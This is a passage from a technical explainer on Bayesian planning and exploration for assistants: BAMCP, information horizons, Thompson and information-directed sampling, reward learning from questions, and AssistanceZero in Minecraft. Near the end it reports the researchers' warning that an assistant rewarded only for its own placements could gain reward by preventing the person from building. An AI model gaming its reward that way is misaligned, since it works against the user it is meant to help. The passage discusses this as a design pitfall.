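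Q + c √(log N / Nₐ)

Here Q is the action's average return in earlier simulations, N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, and Nₐ is the number of those that took the action. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions.

A complete model may contain thousands of unknown parameters, but a single simulation uses only a few. BAMCP therefore samples each parameter only when the simulation first uses it. It also learns from the agent's real experience which actions have tended to do well, and uses this to improve the default policy that finishes each simulation.

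Guez and colleagues proved that the estimated value of the current situation converges in probability to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows. The planner sets ε and stops each simulation once any later reward would be worth less than ε. With γ = 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.01, simulations run for about 90 steps and the error bound is 0.2. The proof requires a large enough c. Any c above 20 would do in this example, but all the reported experiments used c = 3. The theorem also gives no number of simulations that guarantees a good estimate.

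In tests with between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP did best where exploration was hard. In a maze, it earned 965 on average, compared with 671 for the next best planner run under the same limit and 185 for one that solved the mean MDP with an exploration bonus. In the simplest task, the bonus planner almost matched it, earning 386 to BAMCP's 388. Replacing histories with counts greatly shrinks the search space in theory, but it improved BAMCP only marginally because the search already concentrates on a few promising branches.

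These tests had known rewards and unknown transitions. In *Better Optimism By Bayes*, the same researchers used BAMCP on a task where the agent must learn the payoffs. The agent is shown a series of mushrooms from a real dataset, each described by 22 attributes such as colour and odour, and either eats or ignores each one. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5, eating a poisonous one loses 15, and ignoring a mushroom earns nothing. Just over half are edible. With no data and an even prior, eating has an expected payoff of −5, so a planner that uses the mean reward function ignores every mushroom and never learns anything. The BAMCP agent ate some, learned which attributes indicate poison, and finished with a positive return, even though its statistical model did not match how the data arose. Thompson sampling, which plans for one randomly drawn model at a time, did worse with the same statistical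 model.

*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous states and actions, with both rewards and transitions unknown. The belief is a set of weights on several neural networks, each trained to predict rewards and next states from the same recorded data. In three simulated control tasks for a fusion reactor, an existing method that weighted the networks equally had an average return of −71, where 0 would be perfect tracking. Updating the weights during each run raised the return to −28, and adding tree search raised it to −21. Most of the gain in these tasks came from updating the belief rather than from planning ahead with it.

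### How long there is anything left to learn

Once an agent knows the true model, it faces an ordinary MDP. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, use this fact to measure how hard a Bayes-adaptive problem is. They assume a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one. A policy's information horizon is the first step by which the agent is certain of the true model, whatever has happened before then. The problem's information horizon, I, is the largest information horizon of any policy.

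A planner that knows I can solve each candidate MDP separately, and use the full set of hyper-states only for the first I steps. For K candidates, X hyper-states and H steps in total, this changes the planning cost from order

K |S| |A| X H

to order

K |S| |A| ( X I + |S| (H − I) )

With six candidates, 100 states, five actions, 10,000 possible beliefs and a task of 1,000 steps, planning takes about 3 × 10¹² operations. If the agent is guaranteed to know the model by step 10, planning takes about 3 × 10¹⁰.

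The definition is strict because it uses the worst policy. In the A-or-B problem, one question reveals the goal, but a policy that always waits never learns it, so the information horizon is infinite and the measure puts an easy problem in the hardest class. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that taking the maximum over all policies may be too severe and suggest restricting it to a smaller class. The horizon is also infinite when evidence is noisy, as in the tea example, because the drinker's walks to the cupboard can raise the robot's belief to 0.99 or 0.999 but never to 1.

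Epistemic state abstraction reduces both problems by rounding beliefs. The planner chooses a finite set of representative beliefs such that every possible belief lies within a distance δ of one of them. The distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The set must include certainty about each candidate, so a belief that comes close enough to certainty rounds to it, and the information horizon can become finite. If the set has N beliefs and the rounded problem has information horizon J, planning costs on the order of

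K |S|² |A| ( N² J + H − J )

The price is a loss of value. Arumugam and Singh prove that from step h onwards the resulting policy earns at most

4δ (H − h)(H − h + 1)²

less than the Bayes-optimal one, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a ten-step task the bound at the first step is 3,600δ, though no policy can earn more than 10. A guaranteed loss of at most 1 would need δ = 1/3,600. That takes about 1,800 representative beliefs for two candidates and more than 10¹⁵ for six. As with the bound for point-based planning, rounding will usually do much less damage than this, but the theorem doesn't say when.

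Coarse rounding can lead to the wrong action. Suppose the A-or-B assistant rounds its belief to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1 before acting. At 0.6 it rounds to 0.5 and asks, which is correct. At 0.8 it rounds to 1 and serves A without asking, which earns 6 on average, when asking would have earned 8.5.

Arumugam and Singh also require the information horizon as an input to their algorithms, though they concede that a designer will seldom know it. Their theorems are about unknown transitions. They mention that the same model could cover unknown rewards, but rounding a belief would then change the agent's estimate of its immediate reward as well as its predictions of the next state, and their bound does not include the error in the reward estimate.

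### Data cost without computing cost

An agent with unlimited processing power may still need a great deal of experience. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), a paper on language models that reason step by step, gives a simple example. Only one leaf of a binary tree holds a reward, and the agent can return to the root and try again after each failure. A tree with ten levels has 1,024 leaves. A fixed rule that maps positions to moves leads to the same leaf every time, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the reward. A Bayes-adaptive agent rules out each empty leaf it visits, so it is sure to find the reward eventually. This requires almost no planning, but it takes more than 500 attempts on average.

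An agent can need far more data when the reward function keeps changing. In *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) study an agent that goes through many short episodes. Each episode uses one of M reward functions, drawn with fixed probabilities, and the agent isn't told which. The transitions stay the same. The agent knows neither the reward functions nor their probabilities, and the goal is a policy with high expected reward over a single episode.

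Suppose a café serves each visitor two drinks. In one town, half the visitors like tea and juice and the other half like only coffee. In another town, half like tea and coffee and the other half like only juice. In both towns, each drink pleases half the visitors. A waiter who has just seen tea fail should offer coffee in the first town and juice in the second. However many visits the waiter observes, each drink's success rate is not enough to identify the town, so the waiter has to record which successes and failures occur in the same visit.

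With more kinds of visitor, longer combinations can matter. Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm that records combinations of up to d = min(2M − 1, H) payoffs, where H is the length of an episode. To come within ε of the best return, it needs a number of episodes on the order of

(SA)ᵈ / ε²

multiplied by a polynomial in d, H and the number of possible payoff values, raised to the power d. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states and five actions, the first factor is 125,000 for two reward functions and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for five, provided the episodes are long enough. If each reward function fixes every payoff without randomness, the power of SA needs to grow only with the logarithm of M.

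No algorithm can avoid rapid growth in general. Kwon and colleagues prove that, when ε is small enough, some problems require at least

(SA)^Ω(√M) / ε²

episodes, where Ω(√M) means at least some constant times √M. Their hard case works like a combination lock. One sequence of about √M actions has slightly unusual payoffs, but every incomplete part of it produces payoffs that look like fair coin flips. The agent learns nothing from a partly correct sequence, so it has to try almost all of them. Kwon and colleagues leave open how much of the gap between √M and 2M − 1 is avoidable.

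These bounds measure the number of episodes, not processor time. After collecting its data, the algorithm must find a set of reward functions that reproduces the recorded combinations, then compute the best policy for that set. Trying every candidate set may take time exponential in SA, and Kwon and colleagues leave a faster method to future work. A problem can therefore require a feasible amount of data but an infeasible amount of computation, or the reverse, as with the tree of leaves.

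An agent that serves one person with one fixed reward function has a much easier problem than one that meets a stream of anonymous users and must learn what kinds of people there are. All its experience bears on the same θ, so it can estimate the reward for each state-action pair separately. With fifty pairs and 0-or-1 rewards, 400 trials of each pair, or 20,000 in total, would bring every estimate to within about 0.05 of the truth. The lower bound for reward-mixing MDPs applies only to the agent with many users. Even for that agent, the bound no longer applies if it can see the reward every action would have earned, not just the one it took. The number of episodes then needs to grow only polynomially with M.

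### Payoffs that the agent does not see

All these learning results assume that the agent observes its payoff, as it would with a slot machine. An assistant can only infer a person's satisfaction from their behaviour, through a user model. In the Bellman equation above, the payoff r then still counts towards the return, but the agent has to update b to b′ using the observed behaviour instead of r.

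*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) follows this pattern for an assistant that works with a person of limited rationality. It uses a Bayes-adaptive MDP in which the assistant updates its belief about a hidden variable after each transition it observes, weighting each possible value by how well it predicts the next state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) avoids the difficulty in another way, but only for objectives that someone can write down. The designer writes the objective as a logical formula and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it, so the agent has only the transitions to learn.

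A person's responses can be a better source of information about the reward than observed payoffs, or a much worse one. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, someone who knows where the reward is could reveal it by answering ten "left or right?" questions, so the agent would not have to test hundreds of leaves. But suppose people thank an assistant 90% of the time when it brings the right drink and 70% of the time, out of politeness, when it brings the wrong one. If the assistant could see the payoff, it would know which drink was right after serving one. From thanks alone, it typically needs to serve about 36 drinks to raise its belief in the right one from 0.6 to 0.99.

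That calculation requires the correct percentages. An assistant that badly underestimates how polite people are can become steadily more confident in the wrong drink, like the robot whose user model had the two cupboards reversed.

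## Information-directed sampling

An agent can use its belief without planning for everything it might later learn. With Thompson sampling, it draws one θ at random from the belief and acts as if that θ were the true one. This takes very little computation, but the agent never gives up reward to ask a question. Information-directed sampling takes more computation, because the agent weighs what each action would lose now against what it would reveal about the best action.

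### Acting on a random draw

In Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent repeatedly draws θ from its belief, takes the best action for that θ, and updates the belief with what it observes. In an MDP, where researchers also call the method posterior sampling, the agent solves the ordinary MDP for the θ it has drawn and usually follows the resulting policy for a whole episode before drawing again. It therefore solves one ordinary planning problem per episode, however many goals there are.

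The agent chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. If an option has a 10% chance of being best, the agent tries it one time in ten, and less often as evidence against it builds up. This works well when trying an option shows how good it is.

In a repeated version of the A-or-B problem, the user wants the same thing in every round, and the assistant picks one of its five actions each time but never sees whether the user was happy with the result. With Thompson sampling, it serves A with probability 0.6, for an average of 2, and B with probability 0.4, for an average of −2, so it earns 0.4 a round on average. It never asks, because asking isn't the best action for a user who wants A or for a user who wants B, so its belief never changes. Over 100 rounds it earns 40 on average, whereas always compromising would earn 300, and asking once and then serving the right thing would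 earn 989.

The failure depends on the outcomes being hidden. If the assistant could see how each serving turned out, it would know the goal after the first one. Compared with an assistant that already knew the goal, it would lose 9.6 points on average in the first round and nothing afterwards.

Thompson sampling can also be slow when rewards are visible. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) describes a problem in which one option gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra option gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning option. Thompson sampling never selects this extra option because its reward is at most 1/2, but trying it once would identify the winner. With 100 options, Thompson sampling fails about 50 times on average before it finds the winner. Russo and Van Roy admit that this example is contrived. In a more realistic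 one, a shop shows five products at a time to a customer who belongs to one of 100 types. Thompson sampling always shows five products for the same type, so it may need about 100 attempts to find the right type. Showing products for five different types would reduce this to about 20.

### Regret per bit

Russo and Van Roy's alternative uses two numbers for each action a. The expected regret Δ(a) is the average reward of an agent that knows the best action, minus the average reward of a. The information gain g(a) is the amount by which the agent expects the entropy of its belief about the best action to fall once it has seen the result of a. The agent then chooses the action probabilities π(a) that minimise the information ratio

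Ψ(π) = ( Σ π(a) Δ(a) )² / Σ π(a) g(a)

In the repeated A-or-B problem, an assistant that knew the goal would earn 10 per round. The belief of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and one question reduces it to zero.

| Action | Expected regret | Information gain (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve A | 8 | 0 | Infinite |
| Serve B | 12 | 0 | Infinite |
| Compromise | 7 | 0 | Infinite |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | Infinite |
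| Ask | 11 | 0.97 | 125 |

Mixing in another action doesn't help. Asking half the time and compromising the other half lowers the regret to 9 but halves the information, which raises the ratio to 167. The assistant therefore asks immediately and serves the right thing from then on, so its total regret is 11 no matter how many rounds follow. In the original version, which ends with the first serving, asking and then serving earns the full 8.5.

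If the assistant could see how its servings turned out, serving A would also yield 0.97 bits, with a regret of only 8. The ratio for serving A would be 66, so the assistant would serve A and learn from the result instead of asking.

Sometimes the best choice is to randomize between actions. Suppose one action is known to succeed 50% of the time, while another has a success rate of 75% with probability 0.2 or 25% with probability 0.8. The known action has an expected regret of 0.05 and the uncertain one 0.2. The information ratio is lowest when the agent tries the uncertain action with probability 1/3. A deterministic agent that chose the known action once would choose it forever, because it would learn nothing that could change its choice.

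The knowledge gradient, which values an observation by how much it improves the next decision, also fails on this example. A single success raises the probability that the uncertain action is better from 0.2 to only 0.43, so the known action still looks best and the method assigns the observation no value. A second success would raise the probability to 0.69 and change the decision. The first observation still has positive information gain because it shifts the belief.

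The ratio counts only information about the best action, not about θ as a whole. Russo and Van Roy explain why with the example of a shop that can display as many products as it likes. Displaying everything is always best, because the customer then picks a favourite. If the shop valued any information about the customer's tastes, it might hide the favourite to find out the second choice, then hide that too. It would lose sales to learn a ranking it doesn't need.

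### Why two actions are enough

The agent has to choose a probability for each action, but the best mixture never needs more than two actions. Suppose each action is a point on a graph, with its information gain on the horizontal axis and its regret on the vertical. The possible mixtures fill the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. For any mixture inside that shape, another mixture directly below it has the same information gain and less regret. The best mixture must therefore lie on the boundary, which consists of straight edges between pairs of actions.

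A planner can check every pair of actions. If one action has regret L and gives no information, and the other has regret L + D and gives some, the best probability for the informative action is L/D, capped at 1. In the A-or-B problem, compromising has a regret of 7 and asking has 4 more, so L/D is 7/4 and the assistant asks with certainty. If a question lost 10 points instead of 1, L/D would be 7/13, and the assistant would ask with a probability of about 54% in each round. Delaying the question is pointless when many rounds remain, and it adds an average of 6 points of regret to the 20 from the question itself.

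### A bound on total regret

The ratio also leads to a guarantee. Suppose it never exceeds λ. The regret Δₜ in round t then satisfies Δₜ² ≤ λgₜ, so Δₜ is at most √(λgₜ). Over T rounds, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ √(λgₜ) ≤ √(λT Σ gₜ)

On average, the information gains can't add up to more than H, the entropy of the initial belief about the best action, because entropy can't fall below zero. Therefore

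expected regret ≤ √(λHT)

Russo and Van Roy prove the same bound with the average ratio in place of λ. In the A-or-B problem, the ratio is 125 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so the average over T rounds is 125/T and the bound is √(125 × 0.97) = 11, which equals the regret. Thompson sampling gains no information in this problem, so its ratio is infinite and the bound does not limit its regret.

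When the agent sees its payoffs and they vary by at most 1, the information ratio is at most half the number of actions. If rewards are a weighted sum of d features, it is at most d/2, however many actions there are. Thompson sampling has the same guarantees in these problems, so the theory alone gives no reason to prefer information-directed sampling, which takes more computation. Its provable advantage is in problems where the most informative action is never the best one.

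### What the ratio costs to compute

The calculation is easy when the list of goals is short. For each combination of goal, action and observation, the planner needs one probability and a few multiplications. A thousand goals, 50 actions and 10 observations make 500,000 combinations per decision. When there are too many goals to list, Russo and Van Roy estimate regret and information gain from a sample of goals drawn from the belief, using 10,000 samples in one experiment.

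They also propose a variant that replaces information gain with a variance measuring how much an action's expected reward depends on which action is best. The variance is often easier to calculate, and the variant keeps the guarantees above. They compare the methods on slot machines that pay 0 or 1 with unknown probabilities.

| Method | Average regret after 1,000 rounds, 10 machines | Time per decision, 10 machines | Time per decision, 70 machines |
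|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 0.00003 s | 0.00003 s |
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 0.011 s | 0.19 s |
| Variance-based version | 18.1 | 0.011 s | 0.18 s |

In this test, information-directed sampling did roughly six times better than its guaranteed bound of about 107. It took several hundred times as long as Thompson sampling with 10 machines and several thousand times as long with 70, though a fifth of a second is still fast enough for many uses.

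The variance-based version is unsuitable when outcomes are hidden. In the A-or-B problem, asking always has a reward of −1, so its variance is zero and the method treats it as uninformative. Serving A has a large variance because its reward is either 10 or −10. The assistant would therefore serve A forever, with an expected reward of 2 per round, and learn nothing.

### When the agent never sees its reward

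*Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) studies agents that must learn from observations other than their reward, such as an assistant that relies on what people say and do. Each action has a list of features, and its reward is the sum of those features weighted by an unknown θ. Each action also produces a noisy observation of some part of θ. The agent uses a range of values of θ that fit its data instead of a prior. For a finite set of actions, Kirschner and colleagues prove how fast regret must grow with the number of rounds n for the worst-case θ, up to logarithmic factors.

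| What the agent can learn | Growth of regret | For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing it needs, because one action is always best | 0 | 0 |
| Which action is best, by taking actions that might be best | √n | 100 |
| Which action is best, but perhaps only by taking actions it knows are not | n^(2/3) | 464 |
| Not enough to tell which action is best | n | 10,000 |

Information-directed sampling achieves the best possible rate in every row where learning is possible, without tuning. An assistant that can learn only by asking belongs in the third row. The A-or-B assistant still has a total regret of only 11 because its user is truthful and the two goals are far apart. If the answers were noisy and the user might care only slightly more for A than for B, the assistant would have to ask many more questions to learn which goal to serve.

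A simple version of the algorithm takes on the order of d|X|² operations per round for |X| actions with d features. For 1,000 actions and 20 features, that is 20 million operations. A cruder estimate of regret reduces the order to |X|, or about 1,000 operations, which matches the fastest standard methods for slot-machine problems. In problems of the √n kind, the agent can also skip the mixing and take the single action with the lowest ratio, without weakening the guarantee. Kirschner and colleagues show that the mixture's estimated regret is never more than twice that of the action with the lowest estimated regret. The assistant with the 10-point question is exactly at that limit, since its expected regret is 14 and the expected regret of compromising is 7.

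Their method can also choose a good moment to ask. Suppose the user is busy in half the rounds, at random, and asking a busy user loses 9 points instead of 1. An assistant that minimises the ratio separately in each round asks a busy user 58% of the time. If it knows how often the user is busy and minimises a single ratio across both situations, it asks only when the user is free.

### Information that takes several steps to reach

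Information-directed sampling solves a one-round problem in place of a long-term one that is too hard to solve, and it does not account for how many rounds remain. With one round left, the A-or-B assistant would still ask and lose 1 point, when it could compromise and earn 3. This may matter little in practice. In tests on ten machines with normally distributed payoffs, Russo and Van Roy's variance-based version had an average regret of 9.8 over 10 rounds, against 9.2 for a knowledge-gradient method that knew the length of the test. Over 2,000 rounds, the figures were 68.4 and 80.0.

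A worse problem arises when the agent must take several steps before it can learn anything. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain of states with a final reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At every step before the end, the agent can take a known reward and give up the rest of the chain, or earn nothing and continue. It learns nothing until it reaches the end, so the one-step information ratio is infinite for every action along the way. Random exploration rarely reaches the end of a long chain. With 20 states, an agent that flipped a coin at each step would get there about once in half a million episodes.

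Lu and colleagues' solution, value-IDS, compares actions by their long-term value. Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio for state s as

( E[ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ] )² / I(χ; Q*(s, a))

where V* and Q* are the returns available to an agent that knows the true environment. The learning target χ is whatever the agent is trying to find out, such as the best policy, and I is the information that the value Q*(s, a) would give about it. The value of the first step along the chain depends on the final reward, so that step counts as informative even though the agent sees nothing yet. Lu and colleagues prove that in this problem the regret over T steps is at most ½√(τT/2), where τ is the length of the chain. It grows with the square root of the length instead of exponentially.

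They assume that the agent can work out its reward from what it observes, and value-IDS can go badly wrong without that assumption. In the original A-or-B problem, asking is worth 8.5 whichever goal the user has, so its value gives no information about the goal. Serving A is worth 10 or −10 depending on the goal, so it appears to identify the goal completely. A value-IDS assistant would wait 14 turns out of 15, serve A on the other, and earn about 1.2.

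Hao and Lattimore point out that value-IDS has no general guarantee on regret. They instead apply the ratio to whole policies, each of which the agent follows for an episode. The agent can then account for information at any step, but the number of policies is enormous. Ten states, five actions and ten steps allow 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and even a mixture of two is hard to find among so many. Their remedy is to add the information to the reward instead of dividing by it:

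maximise (expected return) + λ × (information gained)

In the first round of the repeated A-or-B problem, asking scores −1 + 0.97λ and compromising scores 3, so the assistant asks only when λ is above about 4.1. The ratio has no constant like λ to set.

In their setting, the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not, and the sum becomes an ordinary MDP. The planner takes the mean of the transition probabilities over its belief and gives each action a bonus equal to λ times the average divergence of the possible environments' transition probabilities from that mean. It then solves a single MDP per episode, much as the POMDP-lite planner did with its bonus for expected changes in the belief. The proof requires the agent's beliefs about different time steps to be independent. A fixed goal violates this condition because the same θ applies at every step. If the agent planned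 to ask the same question twice, the plan would receive the bonus twice, although the second answer would add no information.

The choice of learning target affects how much data and computation the agent needs. Learning the whole environment is the easiest option to compute, but it includes details that make no difference to the best policy. Hao and Lattimore therefore group together environments in which the same policies do almost equally well, and have the agent learn only which group it is in. With ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, the regret guarantee for learning the whole environment is uninformative until about 500 million episodes, because before then it exceeds the largest possible regret. For learning the group, the figure is about 10 million. But constructing the groups requires a search through the space of environments that is too slow to use. Thompson sampling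 has the same guarantee as learning the group and doesn't require constructing the groups.

### Questions about an unknown reward

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) apply the idea of seeking only relevant information to an agent that must ask a person about the reward. They assume that practising in the environment takes few resources but that every question takes many. The agent keeps a belief over reward functions.

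1. Draw several reward functions from the belief, as in Thompson sampling, and find a good policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
4. Update the belief, and repeat until the questions run out.
5. Train a final policy on the mean reward function.

The last step is exact in principle because the agent has stopped learning by then and the theorem on averaging rewards applies. There is no information ratio because the agent isn't yet earning rewards that a question could reduce.

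In one example, a robot collects food for someone but has time to reach only some of it. Two routes might be best. Both reach the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tried to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program answered the questions in place of the person. After 20 questions, the regret was as follows.

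| How the agent chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn most about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| To tell good policies apart, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| To tell good policies apart, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries to learn about the reward function in general did no better than choosing them at random. The new method found much better policies, although its estimate of the reward function wasn't necessarily more accurate overall. It also took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the alternatives. Updating the candidate policies only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one, but lost much of the improvement.

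A version with neural networks learned from 1,400 comparisons between short clips of a robot's behaviour. It took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the simpler methods. It learned faster on average over eight standard tasks, but in a few of them it did worse than asking random questions. Lindner and colleagues recommend their method when answers matter more than computing time. They also warn that a reward model that is accurate only where it affects the current policies may not be the best guide in a different environment.

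### Comparisons for training language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Collecting these judgements is expensive, so it matters which answers are compared. Developers usually pair answers at random. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested several ways of choosing pairs. The best method in their tests organised the comparisons as a Swiss tournament and chose each pair by an approximate measure of information gain. With a small budget for comparisons, it did significantly better than all the others.

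Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the additive method to this kind of feedback in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*. In each round, a person compares one sequence of actions from a fixed baseline policy with one from a policy that maximises expected reward plus a multiple of the information gained. For finite numbers of states S and actions A, their regret bound is lower than Hao and Lattimore's by a factor of √(SA), or about 7 for ten states and five actions, even though the agent sees only preferences. They also give an approximate version that developers can run with standard training algorithms for language models, without building a simplified environment.

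The result is theoretical and depends on the strong assumption that the belief eventually settles on the true environment. The information term includes the rewards along each sequence, which the agent never sees, so it can overstate how much the agent will learn from a comparison. In the A-or-B problem with hidden outcomes, a term of this kind would again make serving A look informative.

### A belief to draw from

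Both Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling require a belief that the agent can sample from, which a point estimate doesn't provide. If the agent is certain of one θ, Thompson sampling always draws that value, and every action has an information gain of zero. A point estimate also omits how much the agent should revise it after new evidence, which Lu and colleagues illustrate with an agent that estimates a coin lands heads half the time. If the agent has never tossed the coin and starts from a uniform prior, one head should raise its estimate to 2/3, but if it has already seen 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, one more should hardly change it.

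Sampling from the belief is simple for some statistical models but not for large neural networks. A common substitute is to train several networks on slightly different versions of the data and pick one at random. Lu and colleagues report that designers typically use no more than ten networks, because each adds to the computation. As in tree search, such a small sample can easily miss an unlikely goal, and the agent would then see no reason to ask about it.

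A wrong user model does as much harm here as in the earlier examples. If the A-or-B user answers at random and the assistant assumes the answer is truthful, it serves the option the user named in every later round. It then earns 0 a round on average, less than it would by always compromising.

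## Assistants with too many possible goals to list

Most of the planners above need either a list of candidate goals or a sample likely to include the true one. Neither is possible when a goal has many separate parts. A small house built from ten kinds of block has more possible designs than any computer could store, and a sample of a thousand would almost certainly miss the one the user wants.

An assistant can still act on its uncertainty without an exact belief about the goal. Designers can train a neural network on many different goals until it acts sensibly while the goal is unclear. Each later decision then takes little computation. Alternatively, a language model can write down a few guesses about the user's intent at each decision and compare the value of asking with the value of acting. This requires no special training, but each decision takes far more computation.

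### Absorbing the belief into a network

Suppose designers train a network on millions of episodes of the A-or-B problem. The user wants A in 60% of them and B in the rest, and the network's input is only what has happened so far in the episode. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return, so if it finds the best possible weights, the network follows the Bayes-optimal policy and asks first. The designers don't have to program Bayes' rule, and the network only needs a memory that holds the user's answer until the next step.

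This technique is called memory-based meta-learning. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as turning probabilistic inference over a sequence into a regression problem. After training, each decision takes one pass through the network, however many goals the training episodes covered.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such networks behave like Bayesian agents, using ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits for which the optimal behaviour could be calculated exactly. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Their memories also had a similar structure, since the researchers could translate a network's internal state into the statistics that a Bayesian agent would keep, such as counts of successes and failures, and back, with little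 error.

These tasks lasted only 20 steps. For the approximation to work in general, *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) requires a network that is expressive enough and a training procedure that finds the global optimum. Even a well-trained network may fail outside the conditions it was trained on. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), every model performed worse as sequences grew longer than those in training.

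The prior is also built into the weights. The A-or-B network was trained with people who wanted A 60% of the time, and it learned to ask which they wanted. If it later serves people who want A 95% of the time, it will keep asking and score 8.5, unless its training covered other priors. Giving them A without asking would score 9 on average.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied training in advance to a much larger problem. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each incorrect one. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses,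 whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

The researchers started from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero has to know where each move leads and what it earns. An assistant with a hidden goal knows neither, since the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the plan. AssistanceZero's network therefore makes four predictions from the history of the game:

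- which action the assistant should take
- how much reward will follow
- which type of block the plan has at each location
- what the person will do next

The tree search uses the last two to simulate the game. It samples the person's action from the network's prediction, adds it to the history, and runs the network again to get new predictions. Unlike root sampling, it never has to sample a complete house.

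The third prediction replaces the belief. It consists of 11,000 probabilities, one for each block type at each of 1,100 locations, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. This loses no accuracy in calculating the average reward for placing a block, because that reward depends on only one location. But it can't represent connections between locations. If a wall of 20 blocks will be either all stone or all wood, the network can only give each location a 50% chance of stone, which treats any particular mixture as just as likely as all stone. Once the person places the first stone block, the network makes a new prediction from the longer history and can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall.

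### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns and does not model the goal or the person. They paired each assistant with a simulated person for 1,000 houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
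|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO with memory applies the meta-learning method to a larger problem, so in principle it could have found the Bayes-optimal policy. The researchers think it failed because the reward was too noisy. The reward depends partly on what the person does, and even a sensible guess about the next block sometimes loses a point. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements are wrong, so it most easily learns to build nothing. AssistanceZero avoids this by learning to predict the plan separately. The designers know the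 true plan of every training house, so they can correct each prediction directly instead of waiting for it to affect the score.

Rewarding PPO only for its own actions made the signal clearer, but it changed the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by preventing the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

Turning off the search during the test made no measurable difference, which shows that AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation at that stage. By then, the network had learned to choose the actions the search would have recommended, so almost all the computation needed for planning is in training. Under the published settings, AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million steps of play with 100 simulations before each, or some 800 million simulations. PPO trained on about 4.9 million steps without search.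 The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would do better with the same amount of computation in training.

### Simulated and real builders

The assistant learns to respond to whatever simulated person it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several user models with the recordings. Models that simply maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast, finishing nearly the whole house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and they finished only about 40% in that time. The best compromise was tree search guided by an imitation model, which finished 75%. Assistants trained with it also worked best with the other simulated people.

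In the final test, 16 participants each built one house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a network that imitated expert assistants. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed that it removed similar blocks after they had broken one or two wrong ones. The imitating network was a weak baseline because its examples of expert assistance came from only nine sessions.

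The game has no action for asking a question, so the assistant learns by watching and being corrected. Misplaced blocks are also easy to remove. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether this kind of training would teach an assistant to ask before doing something irreversible.

### Training language models to ask

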